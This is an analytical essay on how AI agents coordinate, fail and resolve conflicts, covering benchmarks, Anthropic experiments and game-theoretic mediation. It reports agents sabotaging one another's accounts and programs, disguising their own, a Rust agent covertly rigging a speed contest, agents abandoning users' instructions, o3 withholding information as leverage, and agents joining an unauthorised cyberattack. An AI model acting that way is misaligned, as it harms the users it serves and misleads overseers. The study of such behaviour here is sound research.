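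A convention alone might not fix the queue, because an agent that ignored it would probably get more than its share. The agents then face the same prisoner's dilemma as the petrol stations, so somebody has to enforce the limit. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but notes that its success would depend on how willing the agents are to collaborate.

### Teams that share a goal

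Avoiding collisions is only part of teamwork. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the three groups into which they fall:

- **System design.** The task is ambiguous, an agent's role is unclear or a constraint is missing.
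- **Misalignment between agents.** Messages break down, objectives conflict or agents have different pictures of the current state of the work.
- **Verification.** Nobody checks the output properly.

Only misalignment between agents is a coordination failure in the narrow sense. A team can coordinate perfectly and still fail because its task is ambiguous or because it doesn't notice that its joint result is wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that developers can't use the classification to predict which failure a particular design will produce. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer classification of communication failures, which allows several labels for each failure because the causes often interact.

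*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents perform when they have to coordinate, by comparing pairs of agents with a single agent on 652 programming tasks. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same program. The two worked on separate copies but could exchange messages. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. A pair succeeded if the merged program passed the tests for both features. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

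In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature that had to work, some of this drop would happen even without coordination problems. A 68.6% success rate for two features corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates are well below these, so larger teams seem to have had more trouble coordinating.

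Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but this didn't significantly improve the pairs' success. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts, in which two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. Pairs that exchanged a plan at the start had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure that the agents' code works together. One pair divided the lines correctly and still failed because the agents had never discussed what values their code should use.

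Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the main cause of each. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one its partner couldn't check. In the other 26%, communication failed, for example because a direct question got no answer. The broken and uncheckable promises are a small version of the commitment problem in bargaining. When an agent in a separate workspace reports "done", its partner has to take this on trust unless it also gets something to check, such as the finished code.

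Anthropic tried much larger teams of 10 to 80 agents, which had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted their work through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the shared program. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

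The newer models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both merged most of its work and shared files to a meaningful extent. Assigning roles to the agents or making one the chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate shows only that the agents avoided interfering with each other's work.

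Agents that keep to their own files work well when a job splits into independent parts. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 software projects for security flaws. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while agents that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the remaining code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

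Teams have more trouble when the answer depends on combining what different members know. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three strengths of Ann, and each knows a different strength of Ben. Each agent sees three reasons to hire Ann and one to hire Ben, but together they have four reasons to hire Ben. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups of people often get it wrong because they discuss what everyone already knows.

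Anthropic gave problems of this kind to groups of four agents, with 400 trials per model. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time. Those groups did worse than chance because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at pooling information rather than at judging it.

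Making agents more trusting wouldn't be a safe remedy, because an agent that readily believes a lone dissenter will do well with hidden profiles but badly when the dissenter is lying. In a related experiment, an agent made decisions from the reports of four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At the highest rate of lying, Mythos 5 was still right about 85% of the time, but the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

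### Three agents, three languages

Unlike these teams, the three agents in an Anthropic experiment had no common goal. Anthropic told each one to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents in each run were copies of the same model, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran the experiment 120 times with each model and let the agents work for up to four hours each time.

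Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. The assumption was false at first but became true once the agents started acting on it. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds.

| Ending | What happened | Whose instruction prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | The most forceful agent's |
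| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on | The most persistent agent's |
| Truce | All agents agreed on an ending | Depended on the agreement |
| No settlement | The fight never ended | Nobody's reliably |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

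The 98% is encouraging, but a run that ended in a truce wasn't necessarily peaceful. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. All three agents in each run were copies of the same model, so if one was inclined to settle, the others probably were too. A truce needs every agent's consent, so a single agent from another company could have prevented it by refusing to settle.

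Based on the experiment, Anderson warns that as companies train agents more intensively to complete their tasks, small mistakes in instructions could cause surprising conflicts even in settings meant to be cooperative. Each of the three orders was harmless by itself, and the conflict would not have started if someone had compared them first.

### Is a truce a success?

In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human. Some apologised. No user got the program they had asked for, but stopping was still a good outcome because it kept the options open. The agents couldn't know which language the program's owner preferred, whether one of the orders was out of date or whether the users would accept a compromise.

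The drawback of stopping to ask a person is that work halts until somebody answers. The agents often left their apologies and explanations in text files or in notes attached to code changes, which a person may not read for days. An operator who wants agents to stop and ask therefore has to give them a channel that someone monitors, and decide what that person should do when called.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead settled the matter themselves by agreeing that each would build its version and the fastest program would win. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". It won, and the agents assigned to Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully and stopped following their users' instructions.

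Anthropic counts an ending as a truce if all the agents agree to it, so the 98% includes these contests. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the delegation failed despite the successful truce, because the requirements of two of the three users disappeared.

The contest had some merit, since it ended the fighting and produced a working program, and speed is a sensible thing to want from a program. If the users had known that their agents would otherwise fight, they might well have agreed to a contest. But whether the losing users would have gained from this one depends on how much they value a program written in a language that someone else chose.

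Suppose the user who wanted Go values a working Go program at 10 and an unusable program at 0. Suppose also that a fight has a 40% chance of never ending and otherwise gives each agent an equal chance of winning. Finally, suppose Rust has a 90% chance of winning the contest and the other two languages have 5% each. The table gives the Go user's average result.

| | Other languages worth 4 | Other languages worth 0 |
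|---|---|---|
| Fight | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Contest that favours Rust | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Fair draw | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Even the biased contest is better for the Go user than a fight if they can make some use of a program in Rust. But if their staff can only maintain Go, the contest leaves them worse off than fighting would. It therefore isn't a safe Pareto improvement, which must leave no principal worse off than the conflict it replaces. A fair draw is better than fighting in both cases.

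The contest settled the conflict between the agents, but two of the users did not get the work they had delegated. An agent may propose a contest, but it needs its principal's permission to accept one, even a fair draw, whose result would cancel the principal's instructions. The losing agents also had to tell their users that they had stopped work and why, since a user who hears only that the program has been rewritten may assume it is in the language they asked for.

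### Do more capable models coordinate better?

Anthropic's experiments are some evidence that more capable models coordinate better. Its newer models merged more of their work, detected more lies and reached more truces than its older ones, and Mythos 5 was far ahead on hidden profiles. But the newer models were also trained differently, so the improvement may not come from capability alone.

Capable models can also benefit from working in teams. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, which was 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. On ProgramBench, which requires agents to rebuild a program without seeing its code, a team of five reached the same score as one agent 2.2 times as fast, but used more tokens. Each team had a leader, and every member saw the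 whole task. The pairs in *CooperBench* had no leader, did not each see the whole task, and used older models, so we can't tell which of these differences explains why teamwork hurt there but helped here.

The strongest evidence against the idea comes from a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model had to complete tasks that required information held by other copies. Agents kept any information they shared, and all had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. The best policy for each agent was to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks at once.

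The researchers also automated half of the exchange to find out why groups fell short. Low scores indicated that agents didn't share when software made all the requests, and that they didn't ask for the right information or didn't submit their work when software did all the sharing. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the number possible under perfect play.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
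|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks. It understood the game, since it did almost perfectly when software shared the information for it. But it treated a free exchange as a negotiation. In 39% of its private reasoning, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Giving agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Spelling out the best policy helped o3 less, but it doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

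The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues attribute its low score when requests were automated to withholding, but it answered 95% of requests when the agents wrote their own. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have been overwhelmed by the volume rather than uncooperative.

Across the eight models in the study, general capability had almost no correlation with the group's results (0.16). But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows that a more capable model can coordinate much worse than a weaker one, but not that capability is generally unrelated to coordination. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

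More capable agents can also make a conflict worse before they settle it. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked out the other agents before looking for a settlement. An agent that is better at finding a compromise is usually better at sabotage too, and which it tries first depends on its dispositions. Cemri and colleagues, who studied older models such as GPT-4o, also suspect that better models won't be enough to make teams reliable.

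Training may change those dispositions, but Anderson points out that each way of training teams has its own risks. OpenAI believes that agents deferred to other agents in an unauthorised cyberattack partly because they had been trained to work under an orchestrator. Rewarding each agent for its apparent contribution could instead teach agents to claim credit for others' work or hide their own.

Before choosing a model for a team whose agents share a goal, a developer can test the full team to find out whether the agents need clearer rules or an incentive to share. If the agents may receive conflicting instructions, the test should include such a conflict, and the developer should check what the agents did during the conflict as well as how it ended.

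## Mediators in game theory, and software mediators between agents

Agents with conflicting orders may do better by drawing lots than by fighting, but somebody has to run the draw, and every agent has to trust the result. A mediator is a third party, a person or a program, that helps others reach an outcome they are free to refuse. Game theorists study how much a mediator can achieve when every party acts in its own interest.

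### Five kinds of third party

| What the third party does | Power it needs | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an action to each party | A channel that all parties trust, often a private one | What each party gains from each outcome |
| Plays for the parties that delegate to it | Permission to act, and a plan it can't change later | Who has delegated, and which joint actions suit them |
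| Pays or fines | Credible promises of money, or a way to collect fines | What each party did, and what it could have gained by acting otherwise |
| Controls information | Facts that the parties can't get elsewhere | Those facts, and how the parties will react to them |
| Imposes a decision (an arbitrator) | A contract or law that binds the parties | The facts of the dispute, and a standard for judging them |

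A party can ignore advice, decline to delegate or pass up a reward, but it can't refuse a fine or an arbitrator's decision. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) uses "mediator" more broadly, to include platforms that fine principals or restrict which agents they may use.

### Advice that agents want to follow

In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two principals, here called Lena and Sam, each choose a message format for their negotiating agents. Lena has a powerful language model and prefers free-form language. Sam pays more to process language and prefers structured messages. If their formats differ, the agents can't communicate and both principals lose. Lena's payoff is listed first.

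| | Sam picks language | Sam picks structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Lena picks language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Lena picks structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria with a total payoff of 8. In a third equilibrium, Lena and Sam each randomise, picking their own favourite with probability 7/12. Their formats then differ 51% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 11/12, for a total of 11/6.

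A mediator can do much better by tossing a fair coin and announcing the resulting format to both. If the coin picks language, Sam gets 3 by complying and −2 by refusing, so he complies. The total is always 8, and each principal averages 4. A mediator that always announced "language" would also produce a total of 8, but Sam would always get only 3 and might reasonably object to the mediator.

The coin toss is a simple correlated equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives the general definition. A mediator draws a combination of actions, using probabilities that all players know, and tells each player only its own action. These probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the mediator's advice while the others follow theirs.

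For two players, let *p*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that the mediator recommends *j* to one player and *k* to the other, and let *h*(*j*, *k*) be the payoff of the player who gets recommendation *j*. For every recommendation *j* and every alternative *q*, that player's condition is

Σₖ *p*(*j*, *k*) × [*h*(*j*, *k*) − *h*(*q*, *k*)] ≥ 0.

The same condition must hold for the other player. It means that switching from *j* to *q* never raises a player's average payoff, given what that player can infer from the advice about the other player's likely action.

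Private advice can achieve more than a public coin toss. Aumann's example is the game of Chicken, which we can picture as two delivery robots approaching a narrow bridge. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0. The mediator tells both robots to yield, only the first, or only the second, each with probability 1/3.

When a robot is told to yield, the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to go. Yielding earns it 4 on average and going earns 3.5, so it yields. When a robot is told to go, the other will yield, so going earns it 7 and yielding earns 6. Overall, each robot averages 5, which no mixture of the game's Nash equilibria can give to both. But if the robots could read each other's messages, a robot that saw two instructions to yield would go instead, and the scheme would fail. An operator who keeps all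 agents' messages in a shared log would therefore rule out this kind of mediation.

Advice can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It can also fail if the mediator has to ask the parties what they want. For such cases, *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence* (2026) defines a communication equilibrium, in which no player can gain by misreporting private information or disobeying the advice. If a mediator asked Lena and Sam how much each format was worth to them and picked the one with the higher total, both would have reason to exaggerate. The coin avoids this problem because the mediator only needs to know that both prefer a match.

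### Letting the mediator play

A mediator can solve a prisoner's dilemma if the players let it act for them. Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, describes one that he developed with Dov Monderer. In his example, two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The mediator publishes its plan in advance. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one.

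| | Other delegates | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 4, 4 |

Delegating never gives a player a lower payoff than defecting or cooperating on their own, and it gives a higher one if the other player also delegates. Both players delegating is a strong mediated equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can all benefit by changing their actions together. The plan does the same job as the program Match in the petrol game, but the players don't need to submit identical code or read each other's.

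Monderer and Tennenholtz's idea extends to larger groups. In any game that treats all *n* players alike, a mediator can achieve the largest possible total payoff, and no group of up to *k* players can upset the result, if *n* is divisible by *k*! (1 × 2 × ... × *k*). With six agents, this guarantees stability against groups of up to three. If *n* isn't divisible by *k*!, an equilibrium with these properties may not exist.

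In the example, it is also an equilibrium for both players to defect without delegating, since neither gains by delegating alone. In other games, the mediator may have to hurt the players who delegated to punish one who didn't. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of a mediator that punishes someone by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, which harms everyone. The paper proposes that each player instead name the action it would take alone and say whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then looks for the best combination of actions for the delegating players that leaves none of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who name "defect" and delegate still end up with 4 each.

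### Promises that nobody has to pay

Mediators can also change what agents do by promising them money, sometimes without having to pay it. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives an example in which two agents choose between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing a server halves these payoffs. The mediator promises Agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and Agent 2 the same payment if both choose the slow one.

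Agent 1 now does better on the fast server whatever Agent 2 does, getting 13 instead of 4 if Agent 2 chooses the fast server and 6 instead of 2 if it chooses the slow one. Agent 2 does better on the slow server, getting 4 instead of 3 if Agent 1 chooses the fast server and 12 instead of 6 if it chooses the slow one. They therefore choose different servers, and the mediator owes nothing. The same method could separate two copies of a model that keep choosing the same graphics chip, as long as the mediator can tell the copies apart.

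Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost of making an outcome every player's best choice is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to depart from it. The cost is zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma, each player could gain 2 by defecting while the other cooperates, so a mediator would have to pay 4 in total to make both cooperate.

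The advantage of a promise over a coin toss is that an agent doesn't need to trust the other agent to follow the mediator. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies this idea to transport operators, each of which needs to know only its own objective and the payment schedule. However, the mediator has to observe what the agents did, and the agents have to believe that the mediator would pay. The promises also cost money if agents make mistakes. If each agent in the server example chose the wrong server 5% of the time, the mediator would pay an average of 0.95 per round.

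### Choosing which agents to deploy

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediation should begin when principals choose their agents. They treat this choice as a game, the agent-design game, because the best agent for one principal may depend on which agents the others deploy. In their invented example, two players' agents negotiate a contract. Each player chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and Player 2 can also give its agent a market-price tool. Each payoff pair lists Player 1's payoff first.

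| | Player 1: expensive | Player 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: expensive, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2: expensive with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 earns most by using the cheap model, and Player 2 by using the cheap model with the tool, whatever the other player does. In the only Nash equilibrium, they therefore earn 3.90 each, a total of 7.80. Both would earn more if they used expensive models without the tool. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47.

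The ban helps because the tool mostly moves money between the players. It costs Player 2 about 0.91 and adds only about 0.24 to the joint surplus, so each use wastes 0.67. But the ban isn't a Pareto improvement because Player 2's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Under Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, a mediator could get the same result by paying Player 2 about 0.05 not to use the tool. Player 1 gains 0.72 when the tool goes unused, so it could fund this payment and nobody would be worse off.

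Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediation on data from bargaining games between language models. Two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them through alternating offers. The researchers used each pair's average payoffs as the payoffs of the design game. Without mediation, the only Nash equilibrium has Alice choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob choosing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073.

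Restricting both principals to Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash raised the equilibrium total by 11.26%. Recommendations backed by vouchers raised it by 29.6%, to 0.0952. In this scheme, the platform draws a pair of models at random from a chosen distribution, recommends one to each principal, and gives vouchers only if both comply. The vouchers cost an average of 0.0073, so the gain is still about 20% if they are counted as a pure loss.

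These results are calculated from a payoff table, so they don't show how real principals would respond, and the models are old. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash also matters, because if it stays on the list, there is a second equilibrium in which both principals choose it and earn less in total than they would with no restriction. A platform that banned models without such detailed data could easily make matters worse.

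Platforms can also influence design choices through what they reveal. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, a platform knows how creative its users want agents to be, and the principals don't. Each principal wants to match the users' preference, but the platform also wants its agents to differ from one another. The platform sends each principal a recommendation containing random noise that cancels out across principals, so the average setting tracks what users want while individual settings vary. Each principal would do better if it knew the users' preference exactly, so this mediator achieves its own aim at the principals' expense.

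### Tests with language-model agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediation with other ways to make selfish agents cooperate. It tested six language models on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In the mediation tests, each agent proposed a plan for a mediator, the agents voted on the plans, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. In the contract tests, the agents proposed and voted on payments to each other that depended on their actions.

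The scores below are 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners each round, with records of their behaviour | 0.23–0.32 | |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
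| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation is promising because it works between agents that would otherwise almost always defect, and it works even better as stronger models spread. The weaker models were the main obstacle. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator, compared with about 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but acted at random to "stay unpredictable", and it proposed some badly designed mediators. Delegating to a proposed mediator was a Nash equilibrium 80–89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, and about 22% less often in the other two games.

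The agents in *CoopEval* knew every payoff, and the mediator always carried out its plan. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in which two agents kept their objectives private. In a simulated power network, one agent tried to minimise costs and the other tried to keep diesel and battery power in reserve. At the hour the researchers chose to study, the cost agent wanted to run the generators and discharge the batteries, while the reserve agent wanted to turn the generators off and charge the batteries.

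The agents, both built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to settle the conflict in three ways: by negotiating directly, through a mediator agent that proposed compromises, and through a fixed procedure that calculated them. The table gives average scores over 20 trials, where 1 is an agent's best possible result and 0 its worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
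| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation produced the highest total and consistently reached the Pareto frontier, but its results varied widely between trials and were often lopsided. Poudel and colleagues conclude that adding structure made outcomes fairer and more consistent but less efficient. The average scores don't show the gain in fairness, since the two agents' scores are further apart with the mediator than without it. Direct negotiation may have favoured different agents in different trials, and those differences would cancel out in the averages. For a power network, consistency may be worth some lost efficiency, but the mediator gave the cost agent barely more than the midpoint would have.

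The fixed procedure rewards agents for conceding. Each new compromise is a weighted average of their proposals. An agent's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to the latest compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that same compromise. An agent that has moved from 0.6 away to 0.2 away gets a weight of 3, while one that has moved from 0.6 to 0.4 gets 1.5, so the next compromise is twice as close to the first agent's proposal as to the second's. An agent could probably exploit this rule by opening with an extreme demand, so that its later proposals count as large concessions. If the agents haven't agreed after ten rounds, the procedure imposes its last compromise, which in effect makes it an arbitrator.

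A mediator also has to judge when to step in. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation training, with language models playing the parties. In the hardest version, where the parties held firm positions, a mediator designed to notice problems such as misunderstandings and anger raised consensus by 10.65%. A generic mediator raised it by 7.01% and reacted more slowly. But GPT-4.1 scored the consensus in each conversation, based partly on tone and willingness to compromise. Parties can become more agreeable without finding a better deal, so the result is weak evidence about surplus.

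### Ignorant and biased mediators

Most of these schemes require a mediator to know the parties' payoffs, which real parties often hide. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) addresses this problem with a mediator for large congestion games, in which many players share resources such as roads. Reporting honestly and following the mediator's advice is approximately an equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the number of players grows, because each player's report has less effect on the advice. This doesn't help two agents bargaining over one contract, because each agent's report has a large effect.

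Experiments with people suggest that a software mediator can learn some of what it needs to know by asking the parties. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), an automated mediator prepared people for a negotiation over several issues and inferred their preferences with 36% less error than professional human mediators did. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web domain. A language model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed an improved deal, which took effect only if both accepted. People with this mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a 7-point scale.

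Yang and Nyarko's design would suit agents too. The original deal becomes the disagreement point, so a mediator that misjudges the parties' interests does little harm as long as each agent recognises and refuses a worse deal. Agents might still hold back in the first round to gain more in the second, and an agent that misunderstands its principal could approve a bad change.

Even a well-informed mediator may favour its own clients. Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, in *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators*, study how much society loses when each mediator represents one group. Suppose a platform places a warehouse at the median of five customers' locations along a road, to minimise their total distance from it. One broker represents customers at kilometres 0, 0 and 6, and another represents two at kilometre 10. If both brokers report honestly, the warehouse goes at kilometre 6 and the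 total distance is 20 kilometres. If the first broker instead reports that all its customers are at 0, the warehouse goes there. Its customers' total distance falls from 12 kilometres to 6, but the total for all five customers rises to 26.

Bias is harder to notice when one AI provider advises both sides. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models providers that each try to maximise the total payoff of their own clients. In its prisoner's dilemma, both players get −2 if they cooperate and −4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. A provider with 90% of the clients tells them all to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, while a small rival tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small one's average −0.4.

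A single client of the large provider could also average −0.4 by ignoring the advice and defecting. The advice is good for the provider's clients as a group, but each client could do better by ignoring it while the others follow it, which is a problem if clients believe their agent acts only for them. However, everyone would get −4 if all clients defected, so clients may accept the advice if the provider explains it. Shaki and colleagues assume that clients always follow the advice.

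Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the objection that markets may correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention could reduce welfare. They reply that researchers should work out when mediation is needed instead of assuming it always is. Their example supports both the objection and the reply, since a platform would be wrong to ban the market-price tool if the tool added more surplus than it cost.

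### Mediators that help a cartel

The plan that lets two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would also let two petrol stations fix prices. Suppose the stations, North and South, can let a vendor set their prices. The vendor charges the high price at both stations if both sign up, and the low price at a station that signs up alone. If both sign up, each earns 10 instead of 6. A station that leaves earns at most 6, because the vendor then charges the low price at its rival. The stations can therefore keep prices high even if they compete for only one day.

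Tewolde and colleagues warn that the arrangements they tested could support collusion. The Las Vegas hotel ruling doesn't settle whether this vendor would be legal, because the hotels in that case hadn't handed over binding control of their prices.

A vendor can end up running a cartel without setting out to. Shaki and colleagues give the example of an advertising platform that bids for space on web pages on behalf of several advertisers, some of which may want the same space. If the platform maximises their combined profit, it has a reason to stop them from bidding against each other, at the website owner's expense. The researchers also prove that, in repeated play, even competing providers can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, including outcomes in which their clients cooperate against outsiders.

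A mediator that publishes its plan would at least make this kind of collusion easier to detect. With separate pricing agents, an investigator has to infer from prices how each agent would respond to a price cut, whereas anyone can read in the petrol vendor's plan that it charges more when both rivals have signed up. A marketplace could require mediators to publish their plans, and could reject any plan that makes prices depend on which competitors have joined, while still allowing mediators to allocate servers or choose a message format.

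## People as mediators in disputes between agents

Some of the agents in Anthropic's truces stopped work and asked for a human. The person who responds might have to say what they want, help two other people agree, or check a settlement the agents have drafted. Each job needs different knowledge and powers, though people often call all three having a "human in the loop".

### One late delivery, three human roles

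Suppose a bakery's agent buys printed boxes from a supplier's agent for €2,000. The contract promises delivery "early in the week" and "reasonable compensation" for delay. The boxes arrive on Wednesday afternoon, after the bakery has spent €300 on plain boxes for a market that morning. The bakery's agent demands €300. The supplier's agent, which is allowed to refund up to €100, replies that Wednesday counts as early in the week and offers €50.

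The bakery's agent can first show its principal, the owner, the clause, the delivery time and both offers, and ask what day the bakery needed the boxes by. If the owner answers that the market was a last-minute booking and Wednesday is normally fine, the agent can drop most of its claim. If the owner needed the boxes by Tuesday, the agent can argue for that deadline, but the supplier never agreed to it, so the dispute continues.

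A neutral mediator works with both principals and represents neither. The mediator reads the contract and the messages, talks to each principal alone, and asks what they want besides money. The bakery orders boxes every month and would value guaranteed Monday delivery for the next three orders at €240. This would cost the supplier only €60, because its van already passes the bakery on Mondays. The mediator proposes a refund of €100 plus the three Monday deliveries, so the bakery gains €340 and the supplier gives up €160. Splitting the difference between the agents' demands would have given the bakery €175 and cost the supplier €175. Both principals do better with the mediator's proposal, and either may refuse it.

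The agents could have found this trade themselves if someone had told the bakery's agent about future orders and the supplier's agent had been allowed to promise delivery days.

Now suppose that the agents settle without a mediator. The supplier will refund €100, and the bakery will give up "all claims relating to the order". An expert in commercial contracts reviews the draft before it takes effect. The expert compares it with the original contract, checks that each agent had the authority to agree to it, and looks for consequences that a principal wouldn't expect. Under this waiver, for example, if half the boxes turned out to be damp, the bakery couldn't claim for them. The expert sends the draft back and asks the agents to limit the waiver to claims about lateness, but doesn't decide whether €100 is enough, because that depends on what the principals want. An expert who can block a settlement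 has more power than a mediator but less than an arbitrator, who could impose one.

### Authority and accountability

The argument for human mediators has five premises:

1. Agents lack the authority to trade off their principals' interests.
2. People bring legitimacy and accountability.
3. A person can understand the dispute.
4. A person can do so in time.
5. There are enough people for the number of disputes.

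Premise 1 is true only until a principal grants the authority, as the employees in Anthropic's Project Deal did. A bakery could likewise allow its agent to settle any claim under €500. If it hasn't, a mediator can't supply that authority, because a mediator has no more right than the agent to give away the bakery's money. The premise is a good reason to ask the principal, but it is a reason to call a mediator only when both principals have answered and still disagree, or when the best settlement involves something neither thought to mention, such as the Monday deliveries.

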